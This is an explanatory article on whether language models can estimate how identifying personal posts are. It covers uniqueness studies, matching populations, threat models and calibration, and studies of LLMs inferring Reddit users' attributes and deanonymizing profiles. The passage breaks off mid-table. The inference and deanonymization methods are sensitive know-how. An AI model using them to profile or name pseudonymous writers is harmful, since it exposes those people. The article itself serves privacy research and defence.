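# Can language models estimate re-identification risk in personal posts?

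## What a post reveals and what a risk estimate should say

Re-identification means linking a text or record without a name to the real person it is about. People who write under a pseudonym, or type questions into a search engine or chatbot, reveal facts about themselves, such as their town, age, job or illness. Most of these facts are true of thousands of people, but a few of them together may be true of only one. Researchers have started to ask language models to read such texts and estimate the risk of re-identification. A risk estimate is a number that predicts, from the text and before any attack, how identifying the text is.

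The danger is older than language models. In August 2006, the internet company AOL put 20 million search queries online for researchers to study. About 657,000 Americans had typed them over three months, and AOL had replaced each person's name with a number. Days later, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) identified one of them in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County, and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised the searches when a reporter read her part of the list.

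Her log also included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". She had been looking up her friends' complaints to calm their worries, but anyone reading the log might have thought she was ill. The reporters could use the log to identify her correctly and still be wrong about her health.

### Harmless facts in combination

A direct identifier, such as a full name or phone number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, is a detail that many people share, such as age or town, but that can single someone out in combination with others. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of tools that strip identifying details from text, sets the risk at 1 if an attacker recovers even one direct identifier from the cleaned text. Otherwise, it calculates the risk from the particular indirect identifiers the attacker recovers, because their number alone is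 a poor guide. A birth date narrows down who someone is far more than their sex does, and living in Rhode Island narrows it down more than living in California. A 30-year-old woman who runs a company stands out more than a 50-year-old man who does.

The classic study *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used summary tables from the 1990 US census to estimate that the combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth was likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure was 53% with town or city in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

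Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap, but suspected the way the 1990 census reported ages by ZIP code. Sweeney's counting rule is probably part of it too. For each ZIP code and age band, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If no more than 4,380 people of that age lived in the ZIP code, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if more did, she counted none. But if 4,380 people were spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination to themselves. The rule undercounts in crowded ZIP codes, where it counts nobody even though some people are unique, but 87% of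 the population lived where it overcounts.

Golle instead started from the number of people, n, who share a ZIP code, sex and year of age, and assumed that their birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The expected number who share a birthday with nobody else in the group is then n × (364/365)^(n−1). For Americans under 50, the median group held 200 people, and by this formula about 116 of them (58%) would have a unique birthday.

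Almost all of this uniqueness depends on the exact day of birth. When Golle kept the ZIP code and sex but used only the year of birth, the share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 0.2%. People who post online give their age far more readily than their birthday, so the famous 87% figure is a bad guide to what an ordinary post reveals, even if the count is correct.

To name someone whose description is unique, a stranger also needs a list that has the same facts with names beside them. Sweeney bought one, the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. She later tried the same procedure on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had made their DNA data public. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 volunteers she reviewed had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and she named 241 of those 579 (42%) using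 voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page about Sweeney's own project, gives the accuracy as 84 to 97%. The volunteers were not a random sample of Americans, but the result gives some idea of the gap between being the only person who fits a description and being identified by a stranger.

### Counting the people who fit

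The matching population, written k, is the number of people in a stated population who fit everything a text discloses. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, compute it as k = n × p, where n is the size of the population and p the probability that a member of it has all the disclosed attributes at once. Take an invented post from Eastmere, an invented seaside town of 48,000 people:

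> I'm thirty-four, a nurse, and bringing up my daughter on my own in Eastmere. I came off my bike on the seafront in March and I've been on sick pay since. The other women on the ward tell me to ask my parents, but I'd rather sell the car.

Leave the accident aside for now. The remaining facts narrow the town as follows, with shares made up for the example.

| What the post discloses | Share of those left who fit | People left (k) | log2(k), in bits |
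|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Eastmere | | 48,000 | 15.6 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 24,000 | 14.6 |
| Is 34 | 1 in 60 | 400 | 8.6 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 20 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Is raising a child alone | 1 in 4 | 5 | 2.3 |

Each share is a fraction of the people who match all the earlier details. One in 20 of Eastmere's 34-year-old women is a nurse, but among all residents, including children and pensioners, the share might be 1 in 100. Using the town-wide share would wrongly give k = 1 instead of k = 5.

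The last column expresses the same count in bits, as log2(k). This is the number of yes-or-no questions, each splitting the group in half, needed to pick out one person among k. Revealing the author's sex removes one bit of her anonymity, and revealing her age removes almost six. Zheng and colleagues measure errors on this scale because a given difference in k matters most when k is small. Going from 10 people to 5 removes one bit, as does going from 10,000 to 5,000.

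Adding up the bits of information in several facts can overstate how identifiable people are. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that ZIP code, sex and birth date total about 29.7 bits, assuming for simplicity that the facts are independent. The US population is between 2^28 and 2^29, so this is plausibly enough information to identify everyone. Yet by Golle's count, more than a third of Americans share their combination with somebody. The average number of bits can exceed the number needed even when people in crowded places and common age groups share their combination with others.

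### Fitting the text, inferring from it, naming the author

People often treat three questions about a text as one: how many people fit it, which hidden facts a reader could infer from it, and whether a given attacker would name its author. The three questions have different answers for the Eastmere post.

Five people fit, on the facts in the table.

Attribute inference means inferring a personal fact that the text does not state. It can succeed completely without narrowing down who the author is. Suppose Eastmere has one hospital and all five women work there. A reader can then be nearly certain of the author's employer, but k is still 5. The same reader might guess that she has money trouble and is on bad terms with her parents. An insurer or a former partner could use that information if they knew who she was. The guess could also be wrong, as a guess about Thelma Arnold's health would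 have been.

Whether anyone would identify her depends on the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about who attacks, what they know and which tools they have. A stranger with no list of Eastmere's nurses would probably get nowhere. A stranger who had the five names and picked one at random would be right with probability 1/k, or 20%. For a colleague who remembers the accident, k is 1. Zheng and colleagues interpret their own k = 1 to mean that the post's author is exposed to someone who knows of the event and knows a person who fits, perhaps a close friend, but not to the whole internet.

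The 1/k rule assumes that all k people are equally likely to have written the post. Suppose an acquaintance of the five women recognises the dry tone of the last line, and correctly gives one of them a 60% chance of being the author and the other four 10% each. The acquaintance's best guess is then right 60% of the time, even though k is still 5. Such knowledge never makes the best guess worse than one in five, because the largest of five probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least one fifth. An attacker who lacks the names has a lower chance of success than 1/k, and one who knows something more has a higher chance, so 1/k is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk.

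The risk also depends on how much effort an attacker will make. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, a study of Canadian drug-safety data, compares an attacker who will check one possible match with an attacker who will check them all. Against the persistent attacker, blurring the data further does not bring the risk under the common limit of 0.2. The risk falls below that limit only if the chance that a check succeeds is itself below 0.2. A stranger who has five possible names and is willing to phone all of them therefore poses a much greater risk to the nurse than 20%.

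Researchers who anonymise medical records have standard names for some of these attackers. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* describes a "prosecutor", who knows that the target is in the data, a "journalist", who does not, and a "marketer", who tries to identify as many people as possible. *The Costs of Anonymization* gives every record a risk of one divided by the number of records that look like it, including itself, then takes the highest value for the prosecutor and the average for the marketer. The choice of attacker can decide whether a data set passes. If a file contains nine people who look alike and one who looks like nobody else, the marketer risk is 0.2 and the prosecutor risk is 1.

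People have their own attackers in mind when they post. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier interviews in which people who wanted anonymity worried about family, former partners and employers, companies and governments, other users of the same site, and unknown criminals or stalkers. The researchers then showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character checks a draft post with a tool that estimates k, and asked them to write what happened next. One participant took k = 20 to mean a 1-in-20 chance of exposure and imagined the character relieved, while another took k = 100 to mean a 100% chance.

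Krsek and colleagues class both as misreadings. The second clearly is. The first is correct for a stranger who has twenty names and one guess, but badly wrong for the character's employer, and the reader can't tell from k alone which case applies. Their recommendations partly address this. They say a tool should explain how an attacker could use the disclosed facts and how it arrived at the number, suggest rewordings that keep the point of the post, and put the result in plain language. Overstating the danger also does harm. In 25 of the 132 written responses, the character decided not to post, deleted old posts or left Reddit.

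### Calibration and ranking

Once the threat model is fixed, the attacker either names the author or does not, so a risk estimate can be the probability that the attacker names the author. An estimator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among posts given a risk of 10%, for example, the attacker should name the author about 10% of the time. A single post cannot show whether an estimator is calibrated, because a 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

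An estimator can rank posts correctly by risk and still get every number wrong. Suppose four posts have true matching populations of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, and an estimator returns 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 because it measures only order, but every estimate is ten times too high. The author of the first post would be told that she is one of 50 matching people when she is one of five, and that a single random guess has a 2% chance of identifying her when the true chance is 20%. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the size of the error alongside the rank correlation. They count an estimate as accurate if it is within a factor of five of the reference value, which none of these four is.

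The same thing can happen with probabilities. The table below groups 1,000 invented posts by how often a fixed attacker names their authors, and compares the risks that two estimators assign to the posts.

| Posts | Authors named | Observed frequency | Risk stated by A | Risk stated by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 5% |

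This reliability table compares stated risk with observed frequency for each group of posts. A is calibrated. B ranks the posts in the same order but understates every risk by a factor of ten. Krčo and colleagues mention humanitarian guidance that treats a re-identification risk of 5% or lower as acceptable. A website that applied this limit to B's numbers would clear all 1,000 posts, including the hundred whose authors face an even chance of exposure.

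The Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who wrote about checking probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, reduces such a comparison to one number. It is the average of (p − o)² over all posts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the attacker named the author and 0 if not. Lower is better. A scores 0.058 and B scores 0.081. An estimator that ignored the posts and gave each one the overall average of 8.6% would score 0.079. B therefore scores slightly worse than this constant forecast, even though it ranks the posts perfectly. The constant forecast is calibrated but gives no information about which posts are riskier.

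The Brier score barely distinguishes one low risk from another, and most posts carry a low risk. About nine tenths of the difference between A and B comes from the hundred riskiest posts. For the 600 safest, stating 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 0.00005 to the total, although the error is the same factor of ten. A reliability table with separate rows for low risks would show this error.

An estimator that reports only its average estimate of k will understate the risk whenever k is uncertain. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a post fitting one person and fitting nine. The average k is 5, which suggests that a single random guess has a 20% chance of being right. But the guess is certain to be right if the post fits one person and has a one-in-nine chance if it fits nine, so the calibrated probability is the average of those two chances, about 56%.

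"Calibrated" is also used more loosely. Zheng and colleagues call language models well-calibrated for this task because estimates that vary little between runs are more often accurate. High variation is therefore a helpful warning sign, but this pattern does not establish that one in ten posts given a 10% risk leads to exposure.

### Before the search and after it

After searching, an attacker can state the probability that a proposed person is the right one. This probability, called match confidence, is easy to mistake for a risk estimate. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) builds its attacks around match confidence, extending the design of an earlier attack on Netflix ratings. The attacker receives one pseudonymous profile and a candidate pool, which is the set of people or accounts to search for a match, and must either name the best candidate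 or abstain. The difficulty depends on the size of the pool and the chance that it contains the right person. If the right person is seldom there, most guesses will be wrong however well the candidate fits.

A language model then gives each proposed match a confidence, and the attacker acts only on matches above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold improves precision, the share of guesses that are right, and lowers recall, the share of findable people the attacker correctly finds. Lermen and colleagues call this step "calibrate", but choosing a threshold only requires that better matches score higher. One of their methods only sorts the matches, by having the model compare them in pairs.

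Suppose an attacker tries to identify the writers of 100 posts like the one from Eastmere. In 80 cases the attacker finds nothing convincing and abstains. In the other 20 the attacker finds decisive evidence, such as a local news item about a nurse hurt on the seafront, names someone with 95% confidence, and is right 19 times. The match confidence is 95%, but the risk before any search was 19%, because the attacker identified the writers of 19 of the 100 posts. Both figures are calibrated. A writer deciding whether to publish needs the 19%, because nobody knows yet which posts an attacker will find decisive evidence for.

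## Language models that infer personal attributes from Reddit posts

The matching population k depends on everything a text discloses, including details a reader can infer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of attribute inference by language models, gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. That person probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. A tool that missed the clue would greatly overestimate k.

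### The Reddit profiles and their labels

Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as forums for cities, professions and new parents. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded eight attributes wherever they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

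They rated each label for certainty and for difficulty, both from 1 to 5. A fact has difficulty 1 if the author states it outright and 2 if it takes a simple deduction, such as concluding that an author who mentions "my wife" is married. Level 3 takes more thought, such as working out an age from the year someone left school. Levels 4 and 5 need a web search, and level 5 also takes considerable effort. Of 1,184 labels, the researchers kept the 1,066 with a certainty rating of at least 3 ("quite certain").

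Nine models then received the comments and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute. They did not receive the forum names, which the human labellers could see. An age guess counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. For free-text answers such as locations, GPT-4 checked whether the guess and the label meant the same thing, and a person decided the remaining cases. A state did not count as correct when the label was a city.

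GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 85.5% of its first guesses right, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of its first guesses right, and the largest got 66%.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because it allows three guesses. Sex, which accounts for 279 of the 1,066 labels, had only two options, so a model that listed both was certain to be right. For relationship status, three guesses cover three of the four options.

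The two researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. It was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, though part of the time saving came from a script that sent eight requests at once.

### Accuracy by attribute and difficulty

| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess correct |
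|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex, location and relationship status make up 63% of the labels and raise the overall figure. If all eight attributes counted equally, the average would be 81%.

GPT-4's accuracy did not fall steadily as difficulty rose. For age, location, occupation, birthplace and income combined, it was 85% at level 1, 78% at levels 2 and 3, 84% at level 4 and 69% at level 5. Level 4 is probably easier for a model than for a person because it mostly requires an obscure fact, such as where people drink a certain local drink, which the model may know without searching. The level 5 figure is based on only 13 labels, of which GPT-4 got nine right.

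Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that masks names, places, ages and dates. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, so it could still infer more than half of the locations from dialect and context. RAT-Bench later used the same kind of attacker to test such tools.

### What the 85% is a percentage of

The labels used to score the models are also inferences, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether they were right. As a check, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data a second time. When both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may therefore be the labellers' errors, though labels that two people agree on are also likely to be easier to infer. Mistakes that labellers and models share are harder to find. For example, if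 both assume that a nurse is a woman, the model gets credit even when the nurse is a man.

GPT-4's 85% accuracy covers only facts that a person had already inferred with some confidence. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and the test included 1,066 of them (26%). GPT-4 got about 911 right, or 22% of all 4,160. It may have guessed some of the others correctly too, but no one could score those guesses. So 85% is roughly the chance that GPT-4 finds a fact that a careful human reader could find. Its chance of working out any given fact about a Reddit user is probably much lower.

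### Invented people with known attributes

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles, to protect the people in them. They instead published 525 invented examples, and GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these. Some later papers call the invented examples PersonalReddit, which is the name of the original data set, but scores on them are not comparable with the 85.5% on the real profiles.

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger substitute, SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with the same eight attributes and a description of how such a person would write. Language models playing these people then chose which of 103 discussion threads to join and replied to one another, producing 7,823 comments. They were instructed to let the profile influence their comments without stating the attributes. In a test, 40 people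 correctly distinguished these comments from real Reddit comments only 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

GPT-4 tagged the facts that each comment gave away, and a person reviewed the tags. Because every profile is known, Yukhymenko and colleagues could check the human labels against the truth, which nobody can do for the Reddit users. The labels matched the profile 83% of the time. If the people who labelled the Reddit profiles made mistakes about as often, the Reddit labels contain many errors. Yukhymenko and colleagues then kept only the 1,110 labels that matched, so SynthPAI's labels are more reliable but leave out the cases in which a person draws the wrong conclusion from the text.

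GPT-4 was the most accurate of the 18 models Yukhymenko and colleagues tested, at 76%. Its accuracy ranged from 67% for income to 93% for sex. Accuracy fell most from the Reddit data for relationship status, from 91.5% to 79.2%. The researchers attribute the lower scores mainly to a lack of easy cases, since real people sometimes say how old they are and where they live.

*Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025), a paper about a defence, gives results for eight undefended models on SynthPAI and reports some higher scores, including 83.7% for Llama 3 70B and 82.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. These are unlikely to reflect progress, because Yukhymenko and colleagues had also tested Llama 3 models and none of them beat GPT-4's 76%. The two papers probably used different prompts or scoring methods. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker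 than those in use in late 2026.

More recently, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The model's inferences received high scores 90% of the time for the languages a person uses, but only 67% of the time for where the person lives and 45% for family composition. The method differs too much from SynthPAI's for a direct comparison, but newer models evidently still get some basic facts wrong.

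### Guessing from base rates

A guess about an author can be right even if the text reveals nothing. Most people do not have diabetes, so a reader who guesses that an author doesn't have it will usually be right without reading any posts. Measuring what a post discloses requires comparing the guess with its base rate, the share of people for whom it is true.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised this objection to a different kind of attack, which queries a trained model to recover missing facts about people in its training data. On one set of census records, guessing the most common race for everyone was right 78% of the time, while two published attacks were right 65% and 6% of the time.

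For inference from people's public traces, Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, expresses the objection as a formula:

accuracy = L × RA + G

L is the share of questions for which the record contains enough evidence, and RA is the share of those questions that the reader answers correctly. G is the share of all questions that lack enough evidence but that the reader guesses correctly. Suppose a person's posts contain enough evidence to answer 40 of 100 questions. A reader who answers 30 of these correctly and correctly guesses 25 of the other 60 has an accuracy of 55%, but the posts revealed at most 40 facts and the reader found at most 30 of them.

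Al Ameen tested this on 16 invented people and 1,515 questions about them. A simple rule, which always gave the most common answer among the other 15 people, was fully correct on 798 questions (52.7%). Several language models were scored together, with a question counted as correct if any one of them got it right. Together they beat the rule by 8 to 256 questions, depending on the version of the records.

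Asking a model to quote its evidence does not solve the problem. In a companion test on invented companies, Al Ameen examined correct answers that models had backed with word-for-word quotations. The quotation established the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The rest were often guesses from base rates.

This objection is weaker for the Reddit study because the labellers had found evidence for every fact that counted. But a model can still guess such a fact correctly without using the evidence, and Staab and colleagues report no base-rate comparison for the Reddit profiles. Two other results suggest that reading the text contributes a lot to accuracy. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 tweets from 1,900 people, half of them men and half women, and it identified the sex of 90.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Privacy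 Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that guessing the median age for everyone in SynthPAI comes within five years for only 24% of the 300 authors. GPT-4 achieved 69% among the authors whose comments revealed their age.

### Before and after reading a post

Suppose that 2,880 of the 48,000 residents of Eastmere, the invented seaside town, have diabetes. One resident writes under a pseudonym:

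> I never do the cliff path without glucose tablets in my pocket.

Suppose also that 72 residents with diabetes and 24 without it would write something like this, the latter perhaps because they run long distances. Someone who knows only that the author lives in Eastmere should put the probability of diabetes at 2,880/48,000, or 6%. After reading the post, they should raise it to 72/(72 + 24), or 75%.

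Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Before we read the post, the odds that its author has diabetes are 2,880 to 45,120, or about 1 to 16. People with diabetes are 47 times as likely to write the post as people without it (72/2,880 divided by 24/45,120), and multiplying the odds by 47 gives 3 to 1.

The table compares this inference with two others from the same post. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

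| Claim about the author | Probability before reading | Probability after reading | Change, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes | 6% | 75% | 3.6 |
| Is under 70 | 82% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Was born in the country | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The claim about diabetes is the least likely of the three to be correct, but it is the only one from which the reader learns much. A test that scored only accuracy would rank it last. A model could also score well on such a test by ignoring the posts, since "no diabetes" is correct for 94% of the town.

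The same test would count every attribute equally. But learning someone's sex, the attribute GPT-4 infers best, removes only one bit of anonymity, whereas learning that someone in a country of 60 million lives in Eastmere removes about ten. Average accuracy therefore greatly overstates the danger of a model that is always right about sex and usually wrong about towns.

A tool that uses an uncertain inference to estimate k should account for the inference's probability. If it treated diabetes as a fact, it would cut k to 6% of its previous value, and for one in four people who write such posts, it would be counting a group they don't belong to. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, use the term "ghost leaks" for inferences that a model has invented or that reveal next to nothing. They found that small models acting on such inferences rewrote expressive posts into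 empty summaries. A useful risk estimate therefore needs reliable probabilities for the attributes it uses.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

None of the studies above scored the probabilities behind the models' guesses. The closest evidence comes from census data. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces folktexts, a benchmark built from the American Community Survey, which covers about 3.2 million US residents. For each test item, a model receives a short list of facts from one respondent's record and answers a question about a fact left out. In the main task, 17 models received ten facts, such as age, occupation and education, and had to say whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test set contained 160,000 people.

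This suits the question better than a quiz with one right answer per item, because two people can match on all ten facts and still have different incomes. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore often have to give a probability like 60%. The prompt also includes the fact that the person is a US resident surveyed in 2018, because a probability can only be calibrated for a particular population.

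Cruz and colleagues obtained probabilities in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they read the probability the model assigned to each answer letter and averaged over both orders of the answers to cancel any preference for A or B. In the other, they asked the model to state a probability as a number.

Their main measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the forecasts into ten equally wide bands, find the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of people in it. A calibrated model scores 0.

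| Model | Error, multiple choice | Error, stated number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an error of 0.03 after training on 1.5 million other respondents. Yet most of the language models ranked people better. Given one person above the income line and one below, GPT-4o mini assigned the higher probability to the person above it 85% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

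Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests and hold a conversation, generally made the multiple-choice probabilities worse. Base models, which have not had this training, were too cautious, with forecasts bunched around 50%. Tuned models gave many forecasts near 0 or 100%. Llama 3 70B went from 7 points of underconfidence to 22 points of overconfidence after tuning. Asking for a number helped most of the tuned models. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, though its ranking became slightly worse.

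Posts often reveal only a fact or two about a person, so it matters how a model behaves with little information. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's birthplace and race, which are weak predictors of income. The tuned version's forecasts were less extreme than with all ten facts, but still far more spread out than the base version's. A model that behaves this way with a short post would be overconfident in its inferences.

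Good calibration over a whole population can also hide errors for particular groups. In the worst case, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black respondents 17 points lower on average than Asian respondents who were equally likely to have a high income.

The expected calibration error, like the Brier score, is a poor guide when most risks are low. Estimator B in the earlier reliability table understated every risk tenfold, yet its expected calibration error is only 0.077, lower than almost every entry in the table above.

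Income is also only one attribute. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the folktexts software on 316 prediction tasks from 31 data sets about people, finance, medicine and transport. Across the data sets' main tasks, the median calibration error of multiple-choice probabilities was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Cruz and colleagues had found overconfidence, but on many of these tasks a model's forecasts were instead all too high or all too low, although their ranking was still informative.

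An error like that is fairly easy to correct with some known answers, but the correction may not carry over to another attribute. Ren and colleagues found that differences between data sets accounted for only 19% of the variation in how well GPT-4o mini ranked cases, and differences between tasks within the same data set accounted for the rest. So a model that predicts income well from a survey may do badly on marital status from the same survey. Asking the model in advance how well it would do was a comparatively poor way to predict its performance.

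Repeating these tests on newer models is not always possible. According to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), OpenAI's were the only proprietary models in its comparison that returned the probabilities behind their answers. For the other proprietary models, a tester has to rely on the probability given in the written answer. All of this evidence also concerns tidy lists of facts. With a post, a model must also work out what the author meant, so calibration on census records does not guarantee calibration on posts.

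### What people expect a model to infer

People would have less need of such estimates if they could judge what their posts reveal. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Beyond PII* with 240 US adults and 32 comments from SynthPAI. Each participant read four comments and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers had chosen comments that revealed one attribute and preferably no others, but did not tell the participants this.

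Participants noticed the revealed attribute 48% of the time on average. Answering at random would give 40%, because two of the five options counted as a yes. Participants did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% noticed all four revealed attributes, and 14% noticed none. Scores did not depend on how often participants used chatbots.

Someone who answered "very likely" every time would get full marks on this measure. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives equal weight to spotting the revealed attribute and to ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, which the paper compares with 0.40 for random answers. But answering "likely" to everything, or "unlikely" to everything, would score 0.50, so participants gained very little from reading the comments.

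The answer key may explain some of the participants' errors. One comment begins "Turning 30 was chill for me" and goes on to mention driving people around. The correct answer was the author's occupation, taxi driver. A participant who thought a model could infer the author's age had good reason to, but the scoring treats every attribute except the correct answer as hidden. When occupation was the correct answer, participants picked age more often than any other attribute. Wang and colleagues call this hard to explain, and comments like this one may be part of the reason.

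The participants then learned which attribute the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. They succeeded in 28% of cases, meaning a language model could no longer infer the attribute. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded in 50%. Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. One participant changed the taxi driver's "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model still inferred the job. Replacing a detail with something vaguer worked better. For example, changing a mention of an MBA to "my degree" was enough to hide which degree the author had.

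## Risk computed from census records, for tables and for synthetic texts

After inferring the facts in a post, the reader next has to work out how many people share them. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. Census offices release microdata (files of individual records without names) and must first judge whether an outsider could link a record to a real person. Their methods, known as statistical disclosure control, give probabilities that anyone with the full census can check.

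### Unique in a sample or in a population

Census offices usually release only a sample of their records. A record is sample unique if no other record in the sample has the same combination of indirect identifiers. It is population unique if nobody else in the population has that combination. Anyone with the sample can see which records are sample unique, but matching a record to a person is certain to be right only if the record is population unique.

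Suppose Eastmere, the invented seaside town, published the records of one resident in ten. The nurse from the earlier example has the same age, sex, job and family situation as four other residents. If her record is in the file, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the other four women's records are, which would make hers unique in the sample. If an employer who knows one of the five women finds a single matching record, there is only a one-in-five chance that it is hers, because it could equally belong to any of the five. The employer might wrongly take the match as certain.

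Someone who searches the web for the author of a post can make the same mistake. Even if only one Eastmere nurse on a networking site fits the post, other nurses in the town may fit it too.

Skinner and Elliot, in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, a paper from 2002, showed how to estimate from the sample alone how often such matches are right. Their method simulates an attack. Take a random person out of the file, put them back with a probability equal to the sampling fraction π (10% for a one-in-ten sample), and look for records that match them. Putting people back only some of the time imitates an attacker who does not know whether the target is in the file. The search finds exactly one match in only two situations:

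- The person was sample unique and went back into the file, so the match is right.
- Exactly one other record shared the person's combination, and the person did not go back. The match is the other record, so it is wrong.

If n₁ is the number of sample-unique records and n₂ the number of combinations that exactly two records share, the estimated share of right matches is

πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂)

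In *Estimating the Re-identification Risk Per Record in Microdata*, Skinner and Holmes (1998) drew a 10% sample from the 1991 census records of about 450,000 people in one British local authority. The sample contained 1,585 unique records and 531 pairs (1,062 records). Running the simulation once for each person in the sample would produce, on average, 0.1 × 1,585 = 158.5 right matches and 0.9 × 1,062 = 955.8 wrong ones, so about 14% of single matches would be right.

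Skinner and Elliot tested the formula on census records for a similar number of people, where they could calculate how often single matches were right. With samples of 2%, 5% and 10%, they were right 4.3%, 10.5% and 19.9% of the time on average. The average estimate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true figure in each case.

The answer also depends on the direction of the search. The simulated attacker starts with people and looks for their records, so a sample-unique record that fits 20 people in the population can produce 20 matches, 19 of them wrong. An attacker who starts with one record and looks for its owner, as someone trying to name the author of a post would, is right more often. In Skinner and Holmes's sample, 300 of the 1,585 sample-unique records (19%) were also population unique, so this attacker would be right at least 19% of the time. *Measuring re-identification risk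 using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes a more recent estimator that generates an artificial population and simulates this second kind of search on it.

### An early reliability table

Skinner and Holmes estimated the risk for each record, because one person's risk can differ from the average for the whole file. They counted how often each pair of attribute values occurred together in the sample, and fitted a model that reproduced those counts. They used the model to estimate λ, the expected number of people in the population with a given combination of values. If π is the fraction of the population in the sample, the chance that a record unique in the sample is also unique in the population is e^(−(1−π)λ), the probability that nobody outside the sample has the same combination. If λ is 2 and the sample is 10% of the population, the chance is 17%.

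They could then check the forecasts against the full census. The table merges their ten bands into four.

| Forecast chance of being population unique | Sample-unique records | Population unique | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 945 | 30 | 3% |
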